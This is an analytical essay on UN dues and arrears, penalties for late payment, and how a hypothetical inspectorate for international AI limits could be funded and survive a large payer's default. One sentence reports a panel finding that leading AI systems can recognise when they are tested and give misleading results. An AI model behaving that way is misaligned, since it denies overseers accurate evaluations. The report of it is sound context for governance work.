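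A large payer should at least want to keep the UN solvent. In mid-2026, casquebleu argued in *Quick thoughts on the UN financial situation* that the main debtors had shown no urgency about doing so, and that managers should plan for furloughs instead of hoping for a rescue. The American payment that September weakens this argument a little, though the amount was closer to the Article 19 threshold than to what the UN needed.

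### What the statistics can identify

Most quantitative research in this field examines who pays for peacekeeping. In *Sharing the Financial Burden for U.N. and NATO Peacekeeping, 1976-1996*, Khanna, Sandler and Shimizu (1998) measured the share of national output that countries devoted to UN peacekeeping. They compared NATO members with two larger groups and found that rich countries carried a disproportionate burden after the Cold War, most clearly within NATO. When they included non-UN peacekeeping, the imbalance in the 1990s became clearer for NATO and for the largest group, whose members provided 97 per cent of support for UN peacekeeping.

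*Peacekeeping and Burden-Sharing, 1994-2000* (Shimizu and Sandler, 2002) concluded that small countries were to some extent exploiting large ones. It compared countries' rankings by economic size and by peacekeeping burden using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranking countries by income per head instead gave much weaker results, with some evidence of a heavier burden on the rich only within NATO, in two of the later years. *NATO Peacekeeping and Burden Sharing* (Shimizu and Sandler, 2003) again found that large allies carried more of the burden for small ones.

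These results fit the free-rider model, but they are weak evidence that states refuse to pay because others will pay. The UN charged rich states and permanent members of the Security Council higher peacekeeping rates, so some imbalance would appear even if every state paid its bill in full. None of the three studies can identify an effect of Article 19, because the rule was the same for every member throughout.

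*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) analysed 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid, especially grants and general budget support, led recipients to vote more often with the United States. A poor state that loses its vote may therefore lose something it could have traded for aid. The penalty should matter less to the United States, which could still use aid to win other states' votes after losing its own. The study does not test whether the fear of losing a vote makes states pay their dues.

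The best evidence on arrears comes from Brazil. Mir (2020), in *Financing the United Nations Secretariat*, compared members' debts with events in their own countries. Brazil paid its regular dues in full until 2013, when slower growth and a budget deficit began to limit all government spending. Its UN assessment kept rising because the formula uses income data from earlier years, and the Brazilian real fell sharply in 2015. Measured in reais, Brazil's contribution more than quadrupled between 2010 and 2016. By October 2019 it owed the regular budget $143 million and was close to losing its vote. It paid $106 million before the end of the year.

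Brazil fell into debt because of its finances and paid because the deadline was approaching. One case cannot show how large the effect is, but it does suggest that a middle-sized payer under real financial strain will find a large sum to keep its vote. The behavior of other debtors supports this. Chen notes that several members keep their arrears just below the two-year threshold, which they would have no reason to do if the vote meant nothing to them.

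### Capacity, persuasion and enforcement

International lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether penalties are the main reason states keep agreements. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that governments generally intend to obey the treaties they sign, and that when they fail, it is usually because the rules are unclear, they lack money or administrative capacity, or they need time to adjust. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so the Chayeses thought it better to make performance public, help weak governments and press the others to explain themselves.

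Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that an agreement requires little. They called an agreement deep if states behave very differently under it than they would have without it. In a deep agreement a state has more to gain by cheating, so the penalty has to be larger. If states keep an undemanding agreement without penalties, that is little evidence that they would keep a demanding one.

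UN dues are demanding for only a few members. A state that owes $30,000 may need little more than a reminder and a working bank transfer. The UN publishes the names and payment dates of members that pay, a form of the gentle pressure the Chayeses recommended. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2020 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2020) lists 35 members that paid within 30 days. Its list for 2022, *Contributions received for 2022 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2022), has 53. The penalty had not changed, so something else must explain the increase, though not necessarily the publicity.

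The large debts seem to have different causes. The Center on International Cooperation's *How to End the United Nations' Current Financial Crisis* attributes the present crisis largely to withholding and deliberate delay by major contributors, and advice and payment plans cannot do much about either. The Chayeses' account therefore fits most members, but most of the unpaid money is owed by states that fit the account of Downs and his colleagues.

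In *Money and Multilateralism* (2015), Erin Graham argues that funding rules help determine who governs an organisation, which suggests another reason why large payers resist. Members decide together how to spend compulsory dues, but a donor that gives voluntarily for a named purpose can settle the terms with the organisation's staff, leaving the other members with much less say. A large payer that withholds its dues and funds chosen projects gains control as well as saving money, so a penalty has to outweigh both.

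Voluntary gifts cannot simply replace the missing dues. Chen points out in *Preparing for the Worst Case for UN Assessed Funding Under Trump 2.0* that the UN cannot use such gifts for activities that members have budgeted to pay for through assessments.

### Penalties at other organisations

The World Trade Organization (WTO) penalises debtors in stages and starts sooner than the UN. After one full year of arrears, a member's representatives cannot chair WTO bodies and the member no longer receives formal documents. After two years it also loses access to the members' website, and after three it loses most training and technical help. These measures take away things officials use every week, but they matter most to small delegations that depend on the training and technical help. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the United States had suspended its payments despite already being under the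 first stage of penalties.

Unlike the WTO, the UN does not bar countries that are behind on their dues from chairing its committees. PassBlue reported that Nigeria won the chair of the Fifth Committee in June 2026 while its dues for the year were unpaid. The WTO's rule would not have stopped Nigeria, because it applies only after a full year of arrears and Nigeria was months late.

The Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, relies on automatic sanctions. A member with two years of arrears can sign over money that other countries owe it for handling their mail, or agree to a repayment schedule. If it does neither, it can't vote in the union's congress or councils, or sit on the councils. The sanction ends as soon as the member pays or accepts a schedule. The UN lacks this source of repayment because few states are owed money through it, except those that supply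 troops and equipment.

The postal union also charges interest on late dues, as does the International Telecommunication Union. The telecommunication union's convention sets the rate at 3 per cent a year from the fourth month of the financial year and 6 per cent from the seventh. Interest reduces the gain from paying late, but a government that has decided to pay nothing can refuse to pay the interest too.

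The design of these rules is weak evidence of how much extra money they bring in. Measuring that requires comparing collection before and after a penalty took effect, and ordinary variation can hide a small change. At the UN, 144 members paid in full in 2020, 153 in 2021 (UN Committee on Contributions, *Contributions received for 2021 for the United Nations Regular Budget*, 2021) and 146 in 2022, all under the same rules. A rise of five full payers after an organisation introduced interest could therefore easily be chance. The total collected is no better as a measure, because one large member can change it by paying a month earlier. The effect of the test-ban organisation's one-year rule is also hard to measure, as few of its members have a large enough bill to affect the total.

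### Harsher penalties for UN debtors

Charging interest would put the cost of late payment on the states that pay late. At 5 per cent a year, China would have owed at most $18 million for paying its 2026 regular dues almost seven months late, and Kenya about $160 for paying one day late. The American debt of $4.26 billion would grow by $213 million a year. If the Assembly counted interest as arrears, a state just below the Article 19 threshold would have to pay that interest every year, on top of a full year's dues, to keep its vote.

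Members have not agreed to charge interest on late payments. In 2019 the Swiss delegate called for tangible consequences for late payment and rewards for early payment, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Presents Proposals for Resolving Liquidity Challenges in Regular, Peacekeeping Budgets*. The Group of 77 condemned deliberate withholding but wanted sympathy for states in real economic difficulty. Interest would penalize both groups unless the Assembly also granted exemptions. The Fifth Committee normally works by consensus, so the largest late payers would also have to accept a charge on themselves. Chen suggests phasing in late fees to give governments time to adjust, which might win over small debtors but probably not the two largest.

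Guterres proposed in 2019 that a member should lose its vote after one year of arrears instead of two. Chen quotes his estimate that this would have brought in an extra $262 million that year from 48 states, which assumes that all 48 would have paid to keep their votes. Mir thought the change would have little effect on the United States, whose arrears had not exceeded one year's dues in recent years. Its arrears now exceed that amount. With a one-year threshold of about $2.2 billion, the United States would have had to pay roughly another $2 billion after September 2026 to keep its vote.

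The burden would fall on debtors, many of them small developing countries, and members gave the idea little support. Changing the two-year period would also require amending the Charter. Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify an amendment, so the United States could block it. The Assembly could more easily tighten the way it counts arrears, which the UN's lawyers have said takes only a resolution, but that would bring forward the loss of votes by months at most.

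Russia proposed a different kind of penalty in 2026. The UN would restrict the hiring of nationals from states whose arrears exceeded one budget period, freeze payments to contractors registered in those states and limit their new contracts. This would affect American jobs and companies, which may matter more to Congress than one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. But much of the harm would fall on individuals and firms that had no part in the decision to withhold. The Charter also makes competence and integrity the paramount considerations in hiring staff. Ronny Patz, who analyses UN finances, told PassBlue that members were quite unlikely to use such measures.

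### Reserves and borrowing

Other proposals would help the UN keep operating when members pay late, without penalizing them. When members created the Working Capital Fund in 1946, its $20 million could cover more than six months of net spending. To do the same for the 2026 regular budget, it would need about $1.7 billion instead of $250 million.

In 2019 Guterres asked members to raise the fund from $150 million to $350 million. Every member would have contributed according to its share, including those that always paid on time. Kenya's part of a $200 million increase would be $74,000 at its present rate. Prompt payers objected. According to the United Nations, Russia's delegate warned against making states in good standing subsidise those in arrears. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, feared that a larger peacekeeping reserve would encourage debtors to fall further behind.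 The free-rider model supports Canada's argument, because a reserve postpones the cuts that a large payer would otherwise feel. In 2022 members settled on half the increase, and the Assembly moved $100 million of unspent regular budget money into the fund.

Member states more readily accepted the pooling of peacekeeping cash, at first on trial for three budget periods under a 2019 UN draft resolution. No member had to pay more. By that October, the amount the UN owed to states that supplied troops and equipment had fallen from $215 million to $70 million, and Mir thinks the pool helped. This is one of the few remedies with before-and-after figures, but they cover only a few months. Payments by large members could also have reduced the debt. Mir proposed also pooling peacekeeping money with the regular budget, because the two run short at different times of the year. In early October 2019,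 the missions held about $2 billion while the regular budget had a deficit of $386 million. A shared pool would let the UN temporarily use peacekeeping money for the regular budget, but troop contributors would bear more of the risk that it would not be repaid.

*The UN Charter Is Not a Suicide Pact* (Tiefenbacher, 2026) argued that Secretary-General Guterres could act alone, temporarily departing from the refund rule out of necessity and reporting at once to the Assembly, which could then decide. Guterres waited for the member states, which changed the rule that June. Departing from the rule can let the UN keep more cash, but it does not give the Secretary-General power to collect unpaid dues.

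Borrowing would spread a shortage over several years. The UN tried this in 1961, during the dispute over the Sinai and Congo forces, when the Assembly authorised $200 million of bonds at 2 per cent interest. Members repaid the bonds through the regular budget over about 25 years, but some states withheld their share, which eventually added to the arrears. Mir warns that commercial loans would be expensive for an organisation with the UN's payment record, and would work only if all members supported them and promised to pay their arrears and the interest. Prompt payers would share the cost of the interest unless the Assembly charged it to debtors.

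### A lower ceiling and Chen's supplementary assessment

A lower ceiling would make the UN less dependent on the United States. Cutting it from 22 to 20 per cent would shift about $69 million of the 2026 regular budget to other members. They have less reason to accept this than they had in 2000, because the reduction agreed then did not end US withholding and a new one would reward it. Chen considers the idea unworkable because the scale is adopted by consensus, so the members that would have to pay more must agree to it.

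He proposes that the Assembly let the Secretary-General send a supplementary assessment to members below the Article 19 threshold, to cover what those above it owe. If a debtor later paid, its money would go to the members that had covered for it. Suppose the United States were above the threshold and paid none of its $759 million for the 2026 regular budget. The others owe 78 per cent of that budget, so each would pay 28 per cent more. China would pay about $195 million extra, and Kenya about $360,000.

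Chen suggests cutting the budget at the same time so that nobody pays more in real terms. With a budget of $2.69 billion, the other members could cover everything by paying what they already owed. The UN would have no more money than if those members had paid their original bills, but it could count on its budget, and the paying members would gain a claim on the debtor. The scheme also answers an old American objection to paying arrears, that the UN would receive a windfall for work it no longer needed to do.

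The plan has two weaknesses. First, it applies only above the Article 19 threshold, and the United States paid enough in 2026 to stay below it, so the UN would have received nothing extra to cover more than $4 billion of American debt. Second, it weakens the incentive to pay. If others fully replace a missing payment, the service no longer shrinks when a large member defaults. In the example at the start of this section, the large payer would no longer lose $145 million of benefits by refusing, so the penalty needed to make it pay would rise from about $75 million to $220 million. However, governments waiting for repayment would have a direct financial reason to press the debtor.

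The Assembly has not adopted the proposal. Chen told PassBlue by email (*‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes*, 2026) that the UN needed to work around selective American payment without rewarding it. None of the remedies so far does both. Members have accepted remedies that mainly moved cash around. Putting real pressure on a large debtor would require its consent or the agreement of governments that expect to bear the cost.

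### Leaving with the debt unpaid

Even if members were willing to impose stronger penalties, there would be a limit to how severe they could be, because a state can leave. It will stay only while membership is worth more to it than the dues and penalties combined.

The United States showed this at the World Health Organization (WHO), where its share of assessed contributions was 22 per cent. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day in office in January 2025, and the United States treated it as complete on 22 January 2026. By then it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. The WHO's constitution has no article on withdrawal. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the United States paid its financial obligations for the current fiscal year in full. The WHO maintained that the money was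 still due, while the administration denied that it had to pay before leaving.

The WHO's members can suspend a debtor's vote and services, but this is no threat to a government that has already decided to give up both. When the United States left, the WHO lost future dues of roughly $130 million a year as well as the debt. Its members had prepared for this in May 2025 by raising assessed contributions by 20 per cent and approving a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than first planned, so the states that stayed paid more towards a smaller budget, as in a supplementary assessment.

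Trump withdrew the United States from the WHO because he objected to its handling of the Covid-19 pandemic and to what he considered an unfair share of the costs, not because of unpaid dues. He had first tried to leave in 2020. The case is therefore not evidence that a harsher penalty would drive a member out, but it does show that a large debtor can leave without settling its account, as the United States also did at UNESCO in 2018.

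The United States, the UN's largest debtor, has more reason to stay in the UN than it had to stay in the WHO. Chen thinks it is unlikely to leave because leaving would mean giving up its permanent seat on the Security Council, and with it the veto. A penalty that threatened that seat would be far stronger than the loss of an Assembly vote, but it would require an amendment to the Charter, which the United States could block.

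## Could assessed dues pay for inspecting or enforcing limits on AI?

The UN already has two bodies that deal with AI, and its members gave neither an assessed budget of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviews research on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. Neither has the power to inspect anyone, and both exclude military AI from their work.

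### How the UN pays for its AI bodies

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies, asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates". It also encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to give voluntarily and publicly. Assessed dues therefore help only indirectly, by paying some of the staff that UN offices lend to the work. At a UN press conference in February 2026, a journalist reminded Guterres that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue, and asked how it would support the Panel. Guterres said he had no doubt funding could be found for a purpose of global interest.

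In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors of money or help in kind: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund. The Panel's secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The United States and China, the two largest payers of UN dues, are not on the list. The secretariat's staff come from the UN's technology office and from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office, and two of them handle fundraising and logistics. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member states were unwilling to entrust support for the Panel to the technology office alone.

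The Panel's reliance on donors has already raised doubts about its independence. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticized the Panel for naming its donors but not the amounts they gave. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The Assembly had tried to guard against such problems by requiring candidates to disclose their interests and allowing no more than two members of any one nationality. The same doubts would do more damage to an inspection body, because a company could use them to dispute an unwelcome finding.

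The future of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is also uncertain, because the Assembly may reconsider both the Panel and the Dialogue during the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

### No treaty inspectorate yet

As far as public reports show, by November 2026 no government had announced a treaty that would send international inspectors to check limits on AI. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries had signed a treaty creating an intergovernmental AI body based there. Its name suggests that it deals with cooperation. Even if it took up inspections later, it could charge dues only to the states that joined.

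The nearest American equivalent, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, leaves checking to the companies. Six firms agreed that an external auditor should assess whether their safeguards work, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by an author whose team negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government, says the firms only "believe" they "should" adopt these controls. They say they "will" do only one thing, which is meet regularly to agree on standards.

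Proposals for a stronger system are easier to find. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international ban on AI far more capable than humans. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and tracks the chips used for them.

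The large sum the UN has proposed for AI is meant to help poorer countries build and use the technology. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a Global Fund for this purpose. The body did not recommend an agency with powers to verify and enforce, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. A later UN report set out voluntary ways to finance the fund. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the initial target is $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly from governments and philanthropies, and donors would help steer the fund. Guterres (2026) repeated the appeal in February in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*.

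The fund would ask donors to give according to their capacity, the principle behind assessed dues, but would not oblige them to pay. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* warns that technology industry sponsors could use such gifts to gain political influence. This would be a greater concern for an inspection body than for a development fund, because the inspection body would be judging some of those sponsors.

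### A hypothetical $500 million inspectorate

Suppose governments agreed on a limit and created an inspection body with a budget of $500 million a year. That is roughly what the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, charges its members for all its work, and several times the budget of the chemical weapons inspectors. If half the money went on staff who cost $250,000 each, the body could employ 1,000 people. If it had to match the pay of senior AI researchers and each person cost $1 million, the same half would employ 250.

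The members could divide the bill by any scale that international organisations already use. The table shows what some members would owe, in millions of dollars. The last column applies the rates that IAEA members pay before the safeguards adjustment, since some proposals are modelled on that agency.

| Member | UN regular scale | UN peacekeeping rates, 2025 | IAEA base rates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
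| United States | 110.0 | 130.8 | 125.0 |
| China | 100.0 | 118.9 | 96.2 |
| Both together | 210.0 | 249.7 | 221.2 |
| Japan | 34.7 | 34.7 | 33.3 |
| India | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Kenya | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Under a two-year rule like Article 19, the United States could fall almost $220 million behind on the regular scale, or almost $262 million behind at peacekeeping rates, before it lost its vote. A one-year rule like the test-ban organisation's would halve these sums.

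None of the three scales reflects where the inspectors would spend their time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. If members divided the $500 million in those proportions, the United States would owe $375 million, China $75 million and all other members $50 million. On the UN's regular scale, those other members would pay $290 million, mostly for inspections in the United States and China.

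That division is easier to defend if the limit protects everyone. A country with no large data centres could still suffer from a dangerous system built elsewhere, so it gains from inspections abroad. But its government might reasonably ask why it should pay to supervise some of the world's richest companies.

The UN scale also omits Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. The UN does charge some non-members, and its resolution on the scale sets notional rates for the Holy See and Palestine, which take part in some of its activities. China would almost certainly object to similar treatment for Taiwan, so the inspectorate might have to do without Taiwan's dues and negotiate access to its chip factories separately.

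### When the largest payers are also the main subjects

The United States and China pay almost half of the IAEA's dues, but its inspectors mainly check other countries. An AI inspectorate would mainly check the United States and China because, according to the Panel, American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Any serious finding would probably concern a company in a country that pays a fifth or more of the inspectors' budget.

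A government that disliked a finding could stop paying, or it could apply pressure more quietly. It could pay in December instead of January or, if members approved the budget by consensus, delay approval of posts for the inspectors who cover its own data centres. The United States could also withhold its $110 million in dues and offer $50 million voluntarily for inspections in China, or China could withhold its dues and fund inspections in the United States. The inspectorate would have money for the inspections one side wanted but too little for neutral work, and the other side would have good reason to refuse access.

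One default could also lead to another. If the United States stopped paying, China might not want to keep funding inspections that its rival no longer paid for. If both stopped, the body would lose $210 million a year and have to operate on $290 million.

It is reasonable to argue that none of this would happen, because the sums are very small for the two governments and even smaller compared with spending in the industry that would be supervised. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results, which works out to $110 million about every 80 minutes.

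Each government would also get the reliable information it badly wanted about the other. If the United States withheld its dues and the inspectorate cut all its visits by 22 per cent, American officials would learn less about what Chinese laboratories were doing. Two rivals that each fear the other will break an AI limit might value a dollar of inspection at more than a dollar. Under the free-rider model, they would then pay even without a penalty for withholding dues.

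This argument applies best to a government that intends to keep the agreement and suspects the other of cheating. A government would gain from weaker inspections if it planned to cheat, or if it trusted its own intelligence agencies to watch its rival and wanted fewer inspectors at home. Both countries might therefore pay reliably while the agreement was working and stop when inspection mattered most. A missed payment would be an unreliable warning to other members, because both countries have often paid late for reasons unrelated to inspections.

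Even a small bill may still go unpaid. In 2026 the United States did not pay most of its far smaller bill for the chemical weapons inspectors, although it said it valued their mission. The argument that both countries would benefit is more promising, but it is untested because no international body now inspects AI development in either country.

The two could also inspect each other without a common budget. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with each side sending its own inspectors. Neither could then cut off funding for the other's inspectors. But other countries would have no inspectors of their own and would have to trust what the two chose to tell them.

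### Inspection and enforcement need different kinds of money

A body that checks AI limits would need a steady income because most of its costs recur. It would have to keep specialists whom companies want to hire, maintain secure equipment and monitor data centres all year. A large training run may last only a few months, so a hiring freeze or a suspension of visits from September to December could leave a whole run unobserved.

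The work would also keep changing. The Panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and that they can produce misleading results. It also says that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. An inspectorate would therefore have to spend money on research as well as visits, and managers usually find research easier to postpone.

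A rule that takes away a defaulter's vote only after two years is slow for peacekeeping and would be much too slow for AI. One study cited by the Panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double three to six times before the defaulter lost its vote.

Money alone would not be enough, because inspectors also need permission to enter buildings and examine chips, records and models. A government that pays in full can still refuse entry. If it allows inspections but pays nothing, the inspectors may not have enough staff to carry them out. A treaty would need separate remedies for refusing entry and for not paying.

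Enforcement depends much less on a central budget than inspection does. If a state broke the limit, others might stop selling it chips, freeze the assets of its companies or block its exports. Those states' customs officers, banks and courts would do the work, and their economies would bear most of the cost. The enforcement body might need only lawyers, analysts and a secure office. Fifty people at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million, or 2.5 per cent of the imaginary inspectorate's budget.

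Dues could easily cover that amount, but they could not make governments act. A state that earns a great deal from selling chips would base its decision on the lost sales, not on its share of $12.5 million. If the sanctions required a Security Council decision, the United States or China could veto any aimed at itself.

Enforcing limits by force would depend even more on individual states. The Security Council authorised the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991, but the coalition's members used their own troops and money, not UN dues. In the 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay even for peacekeepers whom the host country had accepted. A state being coerced over its own data centres would be even less likely to help pay for the coercion.

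If one bill covered both inspection and enforcement, a government that objected to sanctions could withhold the whole amount, and the inspectors would lose money over a decision they had not made. This is a reason to keep the two budgets apart. But in UN peacekeeping, separate bills make it easy for a payer to fund the missions it likes and skip the rest. The inspectorate should therefore have one general budget, with no separate account for each country it visits. States could pay for enforcement themselves as costs arose.

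### One large payer stops for two years

Such an inspectorate could be funded in several ways, and a simple test is to see how each would cope if the United States contributed nothing for the first two years while every other payer paid on time. The test assumes that the body needs $500 million a year and starts with no debts. For the charge on computing power, it assumes that the US government forbids American firms to pay.

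| Design | Income lost each year | Share of the budget still covered | Owed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN-style dues | $110 million | 78% | $220 million |
| Dues with a $220 million reserve | $110 million | 100% until the reserve runs out | $220 million |
| Charge on computing power | $375 million | 25% | Up to $750 million, by firms |
| Voluntary funding, with the US giving 22% | $110 million | 78% | Nothing |

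With UN-style dues, the inspectorate would have to cut more than a fifth of its work or ask the other members to pay more. If the other members had all paid in January and the inspectorate spent at the normal rate, it would run out of money around 11 October. The United States would lose its vote only at the start of the third year, and a token payment could prevent even that. The inspectorate would keep a legal claim to $220 million, which might be worth something if relations improved, but it could not pay inspectors with that claim in the meantime.

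#### A reserve

A reserve as large relative to its budget as the UN's Working Capital Fund would hold about $36 million, enough to replace the American dues for four months. Covering the full two years would take $220 million. If all members paid into that larger reserve according to the regular scale, the United States would contribute $48.4 million, China $44 million and Kenya $81,400. The inspectors could then work normally throughout the two years. But most of the money replacing the American dues would have come from states that had paid on time, and the United States would lose no service that might persuade it to resume paying.

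A better version would make each large payer deposit two years of its own dues, which for the United States would be $220 million. If the United States stopped paying, the inspectorate would draw on that deposit first, so the inspectors would still get the money and other members would lose nothing. The treaty would have to count a bill as unpaid from the day it fell due, even while the deposit covered it. Otherwise the deposit would delay the penalty by two years. The inspectorate would also need the right to draw on the money without the payer's consent, and would have to keep it somewhere the payer could not freeze it.

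The main obstacle is the first year, when the United States would have to pay $330 million to cover both the deposit and its ordinary dues. A similar one-off cost is probably one reason it doesn't pay its UN dues on time. Governments might agree to build up the deposit over five years, at $44 million a year for the United States, but the protection would be incomplete until then. Even the full deposit would cover only two years of default. In a third year, the inspectorate would face the same gap of $110 million with nothing left to fill it.

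#### A levy on firms or computing capacity

A levy on the firms would raise enough money at a very low rate. Charging 0.1 per cent of the $725 billion that the four American companies planned to invest in 2026 would bring in $725 million, $225 million more than the inspectorate needs. A real levy would have to include Chinese and other companies and use a narrower base than total investment, because Amazon's investment, for example, also includes warehouses.

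Revenue from a levy on investment would be unstable. The same four companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, so the same levy would have raised $410 million that year, less than the inspectorate's budget. A successful limit on AI could also reduce the revenue. If it halved investment from the 2026 level, the levy would raise about $363 million, while inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody resumed the forbidden work. Chemical weapons inspectors lost revenue in a similar way, because charges on states that hold such weapons almost disappeared as those states disarmed. A yearly charge on installed computing capacity would be steadier, because existing chips would still count when firms stopped buying more.

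Somebody would also have to collect the money from the firms. National governments could do this and pass it on, but the inspectorate would then depend on the same treasuries that pay UN dues late. A government could keep the money as easily as it can withhold an assessed contribution.

The inspectorate could instead bill companies directly. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea already pay directly into the international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills, and their governments report the quantities. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from fees on patent and trademark applications, which applicants pay because they want something in return. An AI inspectorate could similarly charge for a certificate that a firm would need before operating a large data centre or selling access to a model.

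Billing firms directly would still require national law. American firms would have to pay only if Congress passed a law making the charge binding, and Congress could later repeal that law or forbid payment. A levy based on computing power would make the inspectorate far more dependent on the United States, whose government could remove three quarters of its income in one step, compared with 22 per cent under UN-style dues.

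The levy would work well, however, against a single firm that defaulted. If a company owed $100 million a year and refused to pay, the inspectorate could withdraw its certificate and the company's home government could fine it. Neither remedy exists for a government that defaults.

Members could collect part of the charge earlier in the supply chain, when manufacturers sell the chips. The Panel notes that a small number of countries control critical inputs for making AI chips, so there would be fewer companies to bill. A government could not block the charge alone if the manufacturer was abroad, although it could put pressure on the manufacturer's country. Sales of new chips would still rise and fall with investment.

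Any such charge would also have to keep inspectors independent of the firms that fund them. A company that hires its own auditor, as the White House Accord allows, can choose one it expects to be lenient. Firms should instead pay a fixed rate into a common account and have no say over who inspects them.

#### A voluntary coalition

If governments paid voluntarily instead of through UN-style dues, the inspectorate in the example would lose the same amount, but no government would owe it anything. A government could also more easily reduce its contribution gradually, since giving less would break no rule.

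The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, relies on voluntary contributions from its member governments. Around the time of the 2026 Bonn climate meetings, it had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, according to the Pacific news agency PINA, though more money may have arrived later. The IPCC (2026) had already appealed to governments for larger contributions, reduced staff travel and left a vacant post unfilled.

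Voluntary money can also come from very few donors. The UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $37 million in gifts to the secretariat of the UN climate treaty between January and August 2026. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million, about a third of the total, and four private foundations gave just over half. An AI inspectorate that got a third of its money from one donor would lose about $167 million a year if that donor left, more than the American share under UN-style dues.

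A coalition could fund the $500 million budget without depending on either AI power. Suppose Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands split it in proportion to their UN rates. Japan would pay about $104 million, Germany $85 million and the Netherlands $19 million. Each country would pay roughly three times what it would owe on the full UN scale, which rich countries can afford. A default by the United States would have no direct effect on the budget, and one by Japan would reduce it by about a fifth.

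The ten governments could hire excellent inspectors, but without American and Chinese consent they could send them only to data centres in their own and other willing countries, which have at most a tenth of the computing power in the Panel's estimate. They would have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies important materials and equipment. They could enforce inspections by refusing to sell to countries that did not admit inspectors. This would not add to the inspectorate's budget, but their own companies would lose sales and their relations with the United States and China would suffer.
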